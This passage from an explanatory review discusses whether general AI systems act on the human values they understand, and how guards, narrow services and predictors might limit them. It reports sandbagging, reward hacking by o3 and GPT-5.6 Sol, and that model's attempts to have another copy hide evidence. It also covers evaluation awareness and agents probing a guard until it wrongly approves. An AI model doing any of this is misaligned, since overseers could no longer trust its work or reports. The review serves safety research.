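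*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) raises the related concern that surveys of models' cultural values often skip systematic checks of whether the answers come from the model or from the design of the questions.

### Offering models what they prefer

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked whether a model's preferences motivate it. They repeated the forced choices with seven newer models and again found coherent rankings, which predicted 94 percent of the choices they had held back for testing. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated texts from Chinese. Each prompt presented the task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. Zhou and Ackerman compared pairs of texts, one produced for an outcome the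 model had ranked high and the other for an outcome it had ranked low. A panel of three language models judged which text was better without seeing the promises. The researchers used other pairs to test whether the models could improve or worsen their work at all.

| Difference between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the first text |
|---|---|
| Prize the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
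| Strong appeal to make an effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class", against "you are skilled" | 61.2% |
| Prize that funds a harmful cause, against no named prize | 40.5% |

The preferred prize didn't reliably improve the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas a direct appeal for effort did so in 25. Coherent preferences in forced choices therefore don't show that a model has goals that drive its work elsewhere. The result covers only writing quality, and the prizes were imaginary, so the models may not have treated them as real. The result is also partly reassuring, because a good translator shouldn't work less carefully for a sponsor she likes less.

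The harmful prizes did affect the work. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that alignment training had probably taught the models to oppose. Some models refused the task, and after the researchers removed the refusals, the remaining texts were still worse than those written for no named prize. In those texts, the models seem to have acted on a value by doing worse work instead of refusing. Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is hard to detect and would be dangerous in a system that people relied on.

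### Cheating that a model can recognise

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own, gives clearer evidence that models act against wishes they understand. It describes repeated cheating by o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In one task, o3 was supposed to write a very fast program, but it wrote one that found the correct answer the scoring software had already calculated, returned that answer, and stopped the software from measuring the real running time. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

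The boat-racing agent had no general knowledge to help it work out what its designers wanted, but o3 could describe what was wrong with its own conduct. METR also tried telling o3 not to cheat, but this made almost no difference, and the model still planned to cheat in most runs. When told that the task would help scientists do research with real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

o3 didn't always recognise cheating, and on some other tasks it reliably judged that its cheating matched the user's intention. The research scenario was also somewhat contrived, and METR can't rule out that the model would have behaved differently if it had believed the stakes were real. The model may have seen some tasks as puzzles in which finding a loophole was part of the challenge. It also may not have had the user's intention in mind when it made the plan, since it was only asked afterwards. But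 when OpenAI ran a METR classifier on the private reasoning from 2,752 of METR's earlier queries, the flagged examples that METR reviewed contained explicit reasoning about how to cheat.

METR found cheating in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on a general set of software and reasoning tasks, though it may have missed some. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks where the model could see how the scoring worked, and o3 cheated in every run of one of these tasks. METR knows of only one case in which a human tester cheated in a similar way, although testers earned more for better scores. Testers had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

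METR attributes o3's cheating to reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever gets a high score, as cheating often does. METR's tests probably resemble the environments in which models learn to score well more than those in which they learn to follow instructions. On this account, o3 cheated because it had learned to pursue a proxy objective, a high score, and its understanding of users didn't override that. METR suggests fixing the loophole in the scoring and warns against simply punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it, because the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

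A year later, a new OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated so often that its abilities were hard to measure. METR (2026) tried to estimate its time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate depended mostly on how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
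|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with the same software for running agents, though the wording of tasks and prompts also affects such rates. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that this conduct was so open and that OpenAI had caught it. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to approve the report before publication. METR says this didn't change any of its conclusions, but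 it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Researchers can also look inside a model to see whether its recognition of harm is separate from its conduct. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this with three small models released in 2023 and 2024, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They recorded each network's internal activity at the end of the user's request and again just before the reply. The earlier activity mainly reflected whether the request was harmful, and the later activity mainly reflected whether the model was going to refuse.

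The models' mistakes showed that a model could internally distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and still respond wrongly. When a model complied with a harmful request, its activity at the end of the request still mostly resembled its activity for other harmful requests. When it refused a harmless one, such as a question about how to "kill the lights" in a room, its activity at that same point mostly resembled its activity for harmless requests.

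To check that these patterns affected the models' judgements, Zhao and colleagues calculated a direction for harmfulness:

harm direction = average activity for harmful requests − average activity for harmless requests

They calculated a direction for refusal at the later point in a similar way. Then they gave the models harmless requests and asked whether each request could cause harm. Pushing the network's activity along the harm direction tended to change the answer from no to yes. Pushing it along the refusal direction made the models refuse ordinary requests but tended to leave the answer as no. This is evidence that a model's willingness to help can change while its judgement of harm stays the same.

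Developers can use a model's understanding of harm even when the model fails to act on it. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that reads the model's harm signal directly. It flagged unsafe requests about as well as, or better than, Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model trained for the purpose. The detector would not work on a model that had never learned what harm is. But the models they tested were small and fairly old, and a user's request is easier to classify than an agent's long series of actions.

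### Whether the gap grows as models become more general

The studies of stated values show no clear trend. In the tests by Shen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 did far worse than the newer models, but Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, scored slightly higher on average than the much more capable Claude Sonnet 4 (about 0.46 against 0.41). In the tests by Rakshit and colleagues, the two small models matched their stated values about as well as GPT-4o did. Huang and colleagues found almost no differences between models in the actions they chose. None of these studies varied breadth while keeping other things equal, so they can't show what limiting it would do.

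Reward hacking gives more reason for concern. METR had the impression that o3 cheated substantially more often than earlier models, and GPT-5.6 Sol later set the record for cheating on METR's tests. But newer models also go through more reinforcement learning and work for longer on their own, and finding a flaw in scoring software takes skill. The increase may come from any of these, and generality may contribute mainly by making models more skilled. A narrow agent can also exploit a badly chosen score, as the boat did. Limiting a model's generality would make it less able to find clever loopholes, but also less able to recognise that it was using one.

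Better training can reduce the gap between understanding values and acting on them without reducing generality. Kutasov and colleagues removed nearly all of Claude's misconduct in their tests by changing its training. Developers reported that evidence themselves, and they also write the system cards that describe a new model's tests and known risks. Trhlik and colleagues cite a recent system card in which Anthropic reported that a model's choices changed substantially depending on who asked and how. That test covered only one family of models and a narrow scenario about welfare.

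Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who set out the research priorities from the Singapore meeting, call the tendency of AI systems to undermine human control a major challenge to safety testing in practice. One such tendency is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. METR saw substantial signs that GPT-5.6 Sol was reasoning about its tests. A capable model may therefore show a smaller gap between understanding values and acting on them in tests than it has in use. A less capable model is less likely to hide its gap in this way.

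GPT-5.6 Sol also misbehaved outside the tests. While monitoring the model's use inside the company, OpenAI found incidents, including attempts to deceive or get around restrictions, and reported them to METR. A model that tries to hide evidence of its misbehaviour probably has some idea that people would object to it, so these incidents don't suggest that it knew too little about what people wanted.

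## Keeping the knowledge while limiting what the system can do

A general AI system can have knowledge of what people want and still act against it, so some researchers would let systems keep that knowledge but limit what they do with it. In their designs, a system learns as broadly as any language model but performs one bounded task, only answers questions, or needs approval before it acts. This leaves the system's understanding of people intact, but it works only if the limits hold.

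### Broad knowledge for a narrow job

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, uses translation to argue that a system can combine very broad knowledge with a very narrow job. A program that translates love letters, contracts and chemistry textbooks needs some knowledge of jealousy, property and acids.

A translation program receives one text, returns another, then stops. Its score depends only on the translation, so training doesn't reward planning ahead. If developers train it to translate well with little computing power, any computation it uses for anything else lowers its score. Extra knowledge of history or engineering improves the translations without giving the program new ways to act. Developers don't need to define translation formally, because the examples, the score and the limits on computing power determine the task.

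A translation system's score is a proxy for what readers want, and it surely leaves some of that out. The disaster Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe requires a system that can raise its proxy score without limit, but a translation system can raise its score only as far as the source text allows. It can still do harm, for instance by getting a drug dose wrong, but only to people who rely on the translation.

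Drexler expects other tasks to work the same way, from driving cars to engineering a city's transport, though he leaves open how many will. He proposes "comprehensive AI services" instead of a single general agent. These would be a large collection of task-focused systems, including some that develop new ones. Together they could do whatever a general agent could, but none of them would need long-term goals. He warns that the same broad knowledge could create enormous risks in an autonomous company with no limits on how it pursued profit.

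Advice is a harder case than translation, because advice that nobody follows achieves nothing. Suppose an adviser program has a transport plan worth 10 to a city that adopts it. A plain account of the plan has a 40 percent chance of persuading the council, and a flattering one has an 80 percent chance. If developers score the program by the results it brings about, the plain account scores 4 on average and the flattering one 8, so the program learns to flatter. If they score each plan by the results it would have once adopted, both accounts score 10, and flattery has no advantage. Drexler recommends the second method, but he concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages have the wrong kind of appeal. The method also requires somebody to estimate the plan's value correctly, and Kumar and Garrabrant expected reviewers to be fooled at that step.

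### A separate model of what people approve of

Drexler would put much of the knowledge of human values in a separate component. Developers would train a model to predict which actions and events people approve of, disapprove of or disagree about. It would learn from news, fiction, advice columns, court records and moral philosophy, and members of the public could compete to find cases it gets wrong. The model would only make predictions. Other systems would consult it when choosing a plan, and developers would consult it when deciding which side effects a new system must avoid.

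This weakens the first step of the objection to caps, the claim that a system must represent people's intentions in order to act on them. Some system must represent them, but it need not be the one that acts. For example, a warehouse program that learned only by trial and error could check its plans against a separate model that represents what an injury is and why it matters to people.

A model that predicts whether people will approve of an outcome does not predict the outcome itself. It could reject a plan to make people happy by drugging them, because the harm is part of the plan, but it would miss a side effect that nobody foresaw. Drexler also thinks that the criteria for approval may be fairly simple for self-driving cars and intractable for tasks that affect human affairs broadly. He expects an imperfect model to predict people's concern better than their approval. A system could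 therefore ask a person whenever it predicts concern and cannot confidently predict approval, so that people review only the cases that need their attention.

### Separating the ability to learn from what is learned

An earlier proposal keeps knowledge of the wider world out of most of a system's parts. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) assumes that developers have an AI system that can improve other AI systems, but that they can't tell what knowledge it contains. "MDL" stands for minimum description length, the size of the shortest description of something. The method has these steps.

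1. The developers have the system write the smallest program that can still learn a wide range of subjects when somebody teaches it.
2. The size limit forces out facts that aren't needed for learning. Vocabulary, for instance, takes up space and is easy to teach later, and no learner can work out Chinese words by pure reasoning. Plans about the outside world should disappear too, because they depend on facts of the same sort.
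3. The developers teach copies of the small program one subject each, using material they have checked.
4. They start each copy from the same saved state for every task, so it can't accumulate knowledge from one task to the next.
5. They connect the specialists into a system that can do useful work.

Drexler describes an engineering system built this way. One specialist discusses requirements with users in words and sketches, and a second turns them into a physical specification. Others propose designs and test them in simulation. Only the specialist that talks to users has to understand them, and the ones that design the product never learn about politics or conversation.

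In this arrangement, the omission problem moves to the point where specialists pass information to each other. Suppose people who live near an airport want quiet nights, but the specialist that talks to them passes on only weight, range and fuel use. The design specialists would then trade away quietness with no way of noticing. Splitting up the system therefore makes it very important that the one specialist that talks to people understands them well.

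Drexler also points out that in some fields it is very hard to judge what a clever learner could infer from the material it receives. Safe components can combine into a risky system, and there is no sharp line between the reasoning used to design a circuit and the reasoning used to plan a strategy. He concludes that these techniques can't ensure safety by themselves.

In 2023, Drexler reviewed his 2019 proposals and noted that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. Instead, a single general language model provided many services, and developers fitted it to each one with further training or instructions. He concluded that generality makes specialisation easier. He also thought that language models had already supplied the model of human approval he had hoped for. A system that tries to serve people can consult one to learn that forced brain surgery is not an acceptable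 way to make them happy.

In 2023, Drexler also accepted that language models had significantly weakened his earlier argument that a single general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He noted that a language model can act as a helper with a small task or as a planner of world conquest, depending on the prompt. The limit on the task therefore depends on how someone has set the model up, and someone else can set it up differently.

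### A predictor that guards an agent

In their Scientist AI proposal, Bengio and colleagues aim to make the general system safe by giving it no goals. They argue that a system is dangerous only if it combines intelligence, the freedom to act, and a preference for some outcomes over others. A chess program prefers winning to losing, but a system trained only to estimate probabilities correctly has no such preference, however much it knows.

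Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes explanations of the evidence and gives more weight to those that are simpler and predict the evidence better. Each additional bit needed to describe an explanation halves its initial weight. A neural network, called the inference machine, then answers questions with probabilities averaged over the explanations. Ordinary training can instead settle confidently on one of several explanations that fit equally well, and if an action looks harmless under that explanation, nobody is warned that it could be harmful under the others.

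As a guard for another AI system, Scientist AI would check each proposed action in this way:

1. It works out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule.
2. It estimates the probability that the action would violate at least one of them.
3. If the probability is above a threshold, the action doesn't go ahead.

*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose the agent works for a hospital, the rule is "don't disrupt patient care", and the threshold is 5 percent. The numbers in the table are invented.

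| Possible meaning of the rule | Probability that this is what people meant | Chance that the patch violates it |
|---|---|---|
| No medical device stops working | 60% | 1% |
| No appointment starts late | 30% | 5% |
| No patient's record becomes unavailable, even briefly | 10% | 60% |

A guard that considered only the most likely meaning would put the risk at 1 percent and allow the patch. Averaged over the three meanings, the risk is 8.1 percent. The chance of violating at least one of them is 60 percent or more. A guard that used either of the last two figures would block the patch, and the agent could then propose installing it at night or hand the decision to a person.

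A guard that listed too many far-fetched interpretations would block almost everything. To be useful, it has to judge well which interpretations are plausible, and that takes broad knowledge of people. In this respect the objection to caps still holds, and the design moves the generality into the guard.

### Whether the guard's forecasts are honest

Language models learn what people write, and people write many things that are false. A model that predicts text well may report that a patch is safe because the supplier's notes say so. Scientist AI would treat "the supplier wrote that the patch is safe" as the observed fact and consider its possible causes, such as the patch being safe or the supplier wanting to sell software. It could then estimate the probability that the patch is safe separately from the probability that somebody would call it safe.

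A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts, as when an election forecast sways voters. If several forecasts would each come true once published, a predictor could steer events by choosing among them. Bengio and colleagues would therefore use a training objective that never depends on what happens after a forecast, which *AI Safety* calls consequence-invariant training. Users could also ask how likely an event would be if nobody read the answer.

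Much of this is still a plan, and Yoshua Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to pursue it. When Bengio and colleagues set out the design, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on explanations short enough for networks much smaller than the leading models to handle, and nobody had shown that the methods would scale. The short-term version is easier to build because it adapts an existing language model as the guard. But that model learned by imitating people and may have picked up humanlike goals, which the full design is meant to avoid. Zhao and colleagues' harm detector is modest evidence that a separate check can help.

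How an agent responds to a forecast matters too. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an agent handling an appeal to restore a video. The agent planned to file a dispute and first consulted a guard called SafePred, which forecast zero risk. The agent took this as confirmation that the procedural requirements had been met, although a forecast of no harm isn't evidence of that, and filed the dispute as planned. This is a single case, and the guard differs from the one Bengio and colleagues propose. But a rule that blocks actions above a risk threshold wouldn't have helped, because a forecast of zero is below any threshold.

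### Specialists taught by a generalist

A general system can also pass knowledge to a narrow one by generating training data. Bengio and colleagues use Go as an example. Its rules fit on about a page of computer code, but playing well takes a large network, and AlphaGo became better than any human partly by learning from games generated from those rules. Scientist AI's world model would take the place of the rules, generating examples to train a narrow system, including rare and dangerous situations that real data seldom contain. The narrow system might gain some of the general system's ability to handle new cases while its knowledge stays limited to its own field.

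For a driving system, the general model could generate thousands of scenes in which a child might run into the road, and mark which responses people would accept. The driving system would learn how to behave without learning what a parent feels. This could save people much of the work of showing it the right behaviour case by case. But the driving system would copy the general model's mistakes, and it couldn't apply what it learned to situations unlike the examples.

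Narrow systems trained this way might still collude, as Bengio and colleagues warn, but Drexler thinks developers can prevent it. They can have some systems propose answers and others look for flaws, since a single honest critic is enough to expose a misleading answer. They can also erase each system's memory between problems and give each one only the information its task requires.

If each critic misses a misleading answer 30 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, three critics will all miss it 2.7 percent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 30 percent. Critics trained on the same internet text may be closer to the second case. The ten models in Huang and colleagues' tests made nearly identical choices, which is a reason not to count ten models as ten independent opinions, though it doesn't prove that models share blind spots.

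### Lending moral knowledge to a game player and a feed

Two experiments have tested a simple form of this division of labour. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021) used 25 text adventure games, in which a player reads descriptions and types commands. The games often reward stealing or violence, or fail to punish them. The researchers labelled the actions in each game by how harmful or helpful they were, and trained agents to score points.

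They then added what they called an artificial conscience, a language model trained on people's judgements of everyday conduct. When this model judged an action wrong, the agent's estimate of the action's value fell by a fixed amount:

adjusted value = expected points − penalty

Suppose a game-playing agent expects 5 points from robbing a traveller and 2 from asking for help. If a language model acting as the agent's conscience subtracts 10 points for robbery, its value drops to −5 and the agent asks for help. Agents with the conscience did less harm and scored about as well as agents without it. The agent itself needed no moral knowledge because the language model supplied it. However, these agents played poorly and got through only a small part of each game, so the experiment can't show what a skilled agent would have done.

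Piccardi and colleagues tried the same division of labour on social media feeds in a 2025 study in *Science*. During the 2024 American presidential campaign, they used a language model to find posts on X that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. Software in participants' browsers then moved these posts down the feed for some participants and up for others, without X's involvement. After ten days, seeing fewer of the posts had warmed participants' feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more had cooled them by about the same amount.

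The platform's ranking software stayed as narrow as before, and the language model judged hostility, which an engagement score doesn't measure. The effect was small, but so was the change to the feed. The same judgements could be used to make people more or less hostile, depending on which way the researchers moved the posts. When a model of human values is a separate component, its effects depend on the purposes of whoever decides how to use its output.

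### An agent that looks for the judge's mistakes

Neither experiment included a system that could search for errors in the language model's judgements. Suppose a guard wrongly approves 1 percent of harmful plans, and its mistakes are independent. An agent that submits one harmful plan has a 1 percent chance of getting it through. If it submits 300 variations, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. This can happen without any intent to deceive, if the agent keeps revising its plan until the guard approves it.

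Training an agent against the guard builds this search into the agent. If developers reward the agent whenever the guard approves an action, it learns which actions the guard approves, including those approved by mistake. METR similarly warned about punishing models whenever a monitor catches them. Developers can reduce the problem by using the guard to block actions but not to train the agent, and by calling in a person after a few rejections. Bengio and colleagues would also use the guard during an agent's training, to suggest safer changes and generate difficult tests. That could be valuable, but it gives the agent more chances to learn the guard's weak points.

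They propose several defences. The guard can use more computing power on a question when its first estimate is uncertain. It can refuse questions based on contradictory or extremely improbable assumptions, because probabilities are unreliable there and an agent could exploit them. Most importantly, the guard has to be at least as capable as the system it guards. Guarding a general agent therefore requires another general system that is just as strong, so the design doesn't reduce the generality of the most powerful AI. Guarding a narrow agent is easier because the guard has to match its skill in only one field, though the guard also needs the broad knowledge of people that the agent lacks.

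### Why people want agents

These designs also have to compete with systems that act for themselves. Drexler expected the incentive to build risky, self-transforming agents to be "remarkably small", because a collection of AI services could do the same work. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that only give information would lose to systems that act.

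One of his reasons is that requiring a person to approve every step slows the work down. If a task has 200 steps, and the system takes one second on each while a person needs 30 seconds to check it, the work takes a little over three minutes without checks and more than an hour and a half with them. A user can avoid the delay by approving everything without reading it, but then the checks are useless.

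Branwen also argues that acting makes a system better at learning. A system that can decide which data to look at, which experiments to run and how long to think will learn faster than one that only receives what people give it. Bengio and colleagues partly answer this by suggesting that their predictor could estimate how much each possible experiment would reduce its uncertainty, and people could then choose which ones to run. This could let a predictor without goals guide its own learning in science, though it would still be slower than a system that ran the experiments itself.

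One reader of Drexler's 2023 review objected that somebody who wants to get rich would pay a great deal for an agent that earns money without supervision, even if society would be equally productive with AI services. Another argued that in a military conflict, the side that lets its systems decide fastest gains an advantage. Drexler had come to think that general agents would probably be built, although he saw no good argument that they would be more valuable than AI services.

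Branwen's prediction has mostly proved correct so far. In 2025, companies released AI agents at a rapidly increasing rate and gave them more autonomy. By early 2026, the freely available agent OpenClaw and its offshoots were spreading faster than any earlier open-source project. Guards suit this market better than pure question-answering systems because they let the agent act and interrupt only when the estimated risk is high.

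### Lifting a limit on use

Even a system designed to have no goals can become part of one that has them. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could ask Scientist AI what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report what happened, and ask again. A simple program could run this loop without a person. The combined system would then pursue a goal, although Scientist AI itself only predicts. A user could also ask directly for the design of a weapon. Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of Scientist AI to check questions and answers for danger, but they stress that technical measures aren't enough without laws and international agreements.

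Such checks work as long as the developer runs the model on its own computers. People who can download the model can remove the checks and write their own loop. Further training can also repurpose a bounded system, and broad knowledge makes this easier, as Drexler found it does for specialisation. A limit on knowledge lasts longer, as O'Brien and colleagues showed with their filtered models.

Developers can combine the two approaches by removing a few dangerous specialist subjects from a model's training data, leaving its knowledge of people intact, and limiting what it may do. The guard that checks the model's actions still needs some of the removed knowledge to recognise, for example, that a proposed laboratory procedure would make a pathogen more dangerous. Developers could release the filtered model widely and keep the guard on protected computers, but anyone who stole the guard would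 have that knowledge.
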